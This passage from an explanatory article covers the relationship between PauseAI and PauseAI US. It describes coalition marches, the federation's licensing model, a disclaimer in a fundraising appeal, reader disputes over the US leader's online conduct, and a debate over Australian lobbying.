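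The marches brought together people PauseAI US had tried to keep apart. Futurism noted that Guido Reichstadter, one of the two activists Elmore had expelled, joined the march in March. Stop the AI Race is a separate campaign from Stop AI despite the similar name, and his presence doesn't make the march a Stop AI event. But PauseAI US has much less control over who stands beside its members at a coalition march than at its own rally.

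### How PauseAI now describes PauseAI US

PauseAI's website listed Elmore among the heads of its national chapters, but da Rui and Fournes opened their fundraising appeal, around June 2026, by noting that PauseAI US was "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach". They described PauseAI as a federation whose chapters adopt shared values, messages and a code of conduct, and use the name under a licence that the central organisation can revoke. They did not say whether PauseAI US has such a licence.

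The division between PauseAI and PauseAI US was less clear in practice. PauseAI had listed American events in its own campaigns, and its website hosted a flyer for Pittsburgh and a page of suggested actions for New York. Some American volunteers evidently dealt with the international organisation as well as, or instead of, PauseAI US.

Readers of the appeal doubted that the disclaimer would work. One argued that anything either organisation did, good or bad, would reflect on the other as long as they shared a name, but wasn't sure this needed fixing. Another found it impossible to judge PauseAI without considering PauseAI US, and wanted a franker account of how closely the two had developed together. This reader mainly objected to Elmore's conduct online, including what the reader described as unwarranted personal attacks on the reader and others in AI safety. The reader pointed out that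 Elmore had said her posts represented the worldview of PauseAI US.

Alvaro Cuba, the development director of PauseAI US, defended her. He said she was confronting people who joined AI companies with the group's belief that such work is morally wrong, and that somebody should. Another commenter pointed out to him that the complaint was about how she criticised AI workers, not whether she should. Another reader looked through her posts and thought her influence was probably positive on balance. The quarrel matters for protests because an organisation that relies on volunteers and sympathetic allies can lose both over its leader's manners, even when they agree with its demands.

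Da Rui wrote that Fournes knew the history better and would reply when he returned from leave.

One reader thought PauseAI's strategy was close to the best available but had not donated because the organisation did not operate in the United States or China, where companies build the most advanced AI. The reader guessed that a treaty would be about three times as likely if American rather than Australian policymakers pushed for it, but admitted having no evidence for the number. Australian volunteers replied that their country has ties with both powers, and that a proposal from a less involved state might look less like surrender to either. They added that, as Australians, they could not lobby Congress as constituents, so they lobbied their own government.
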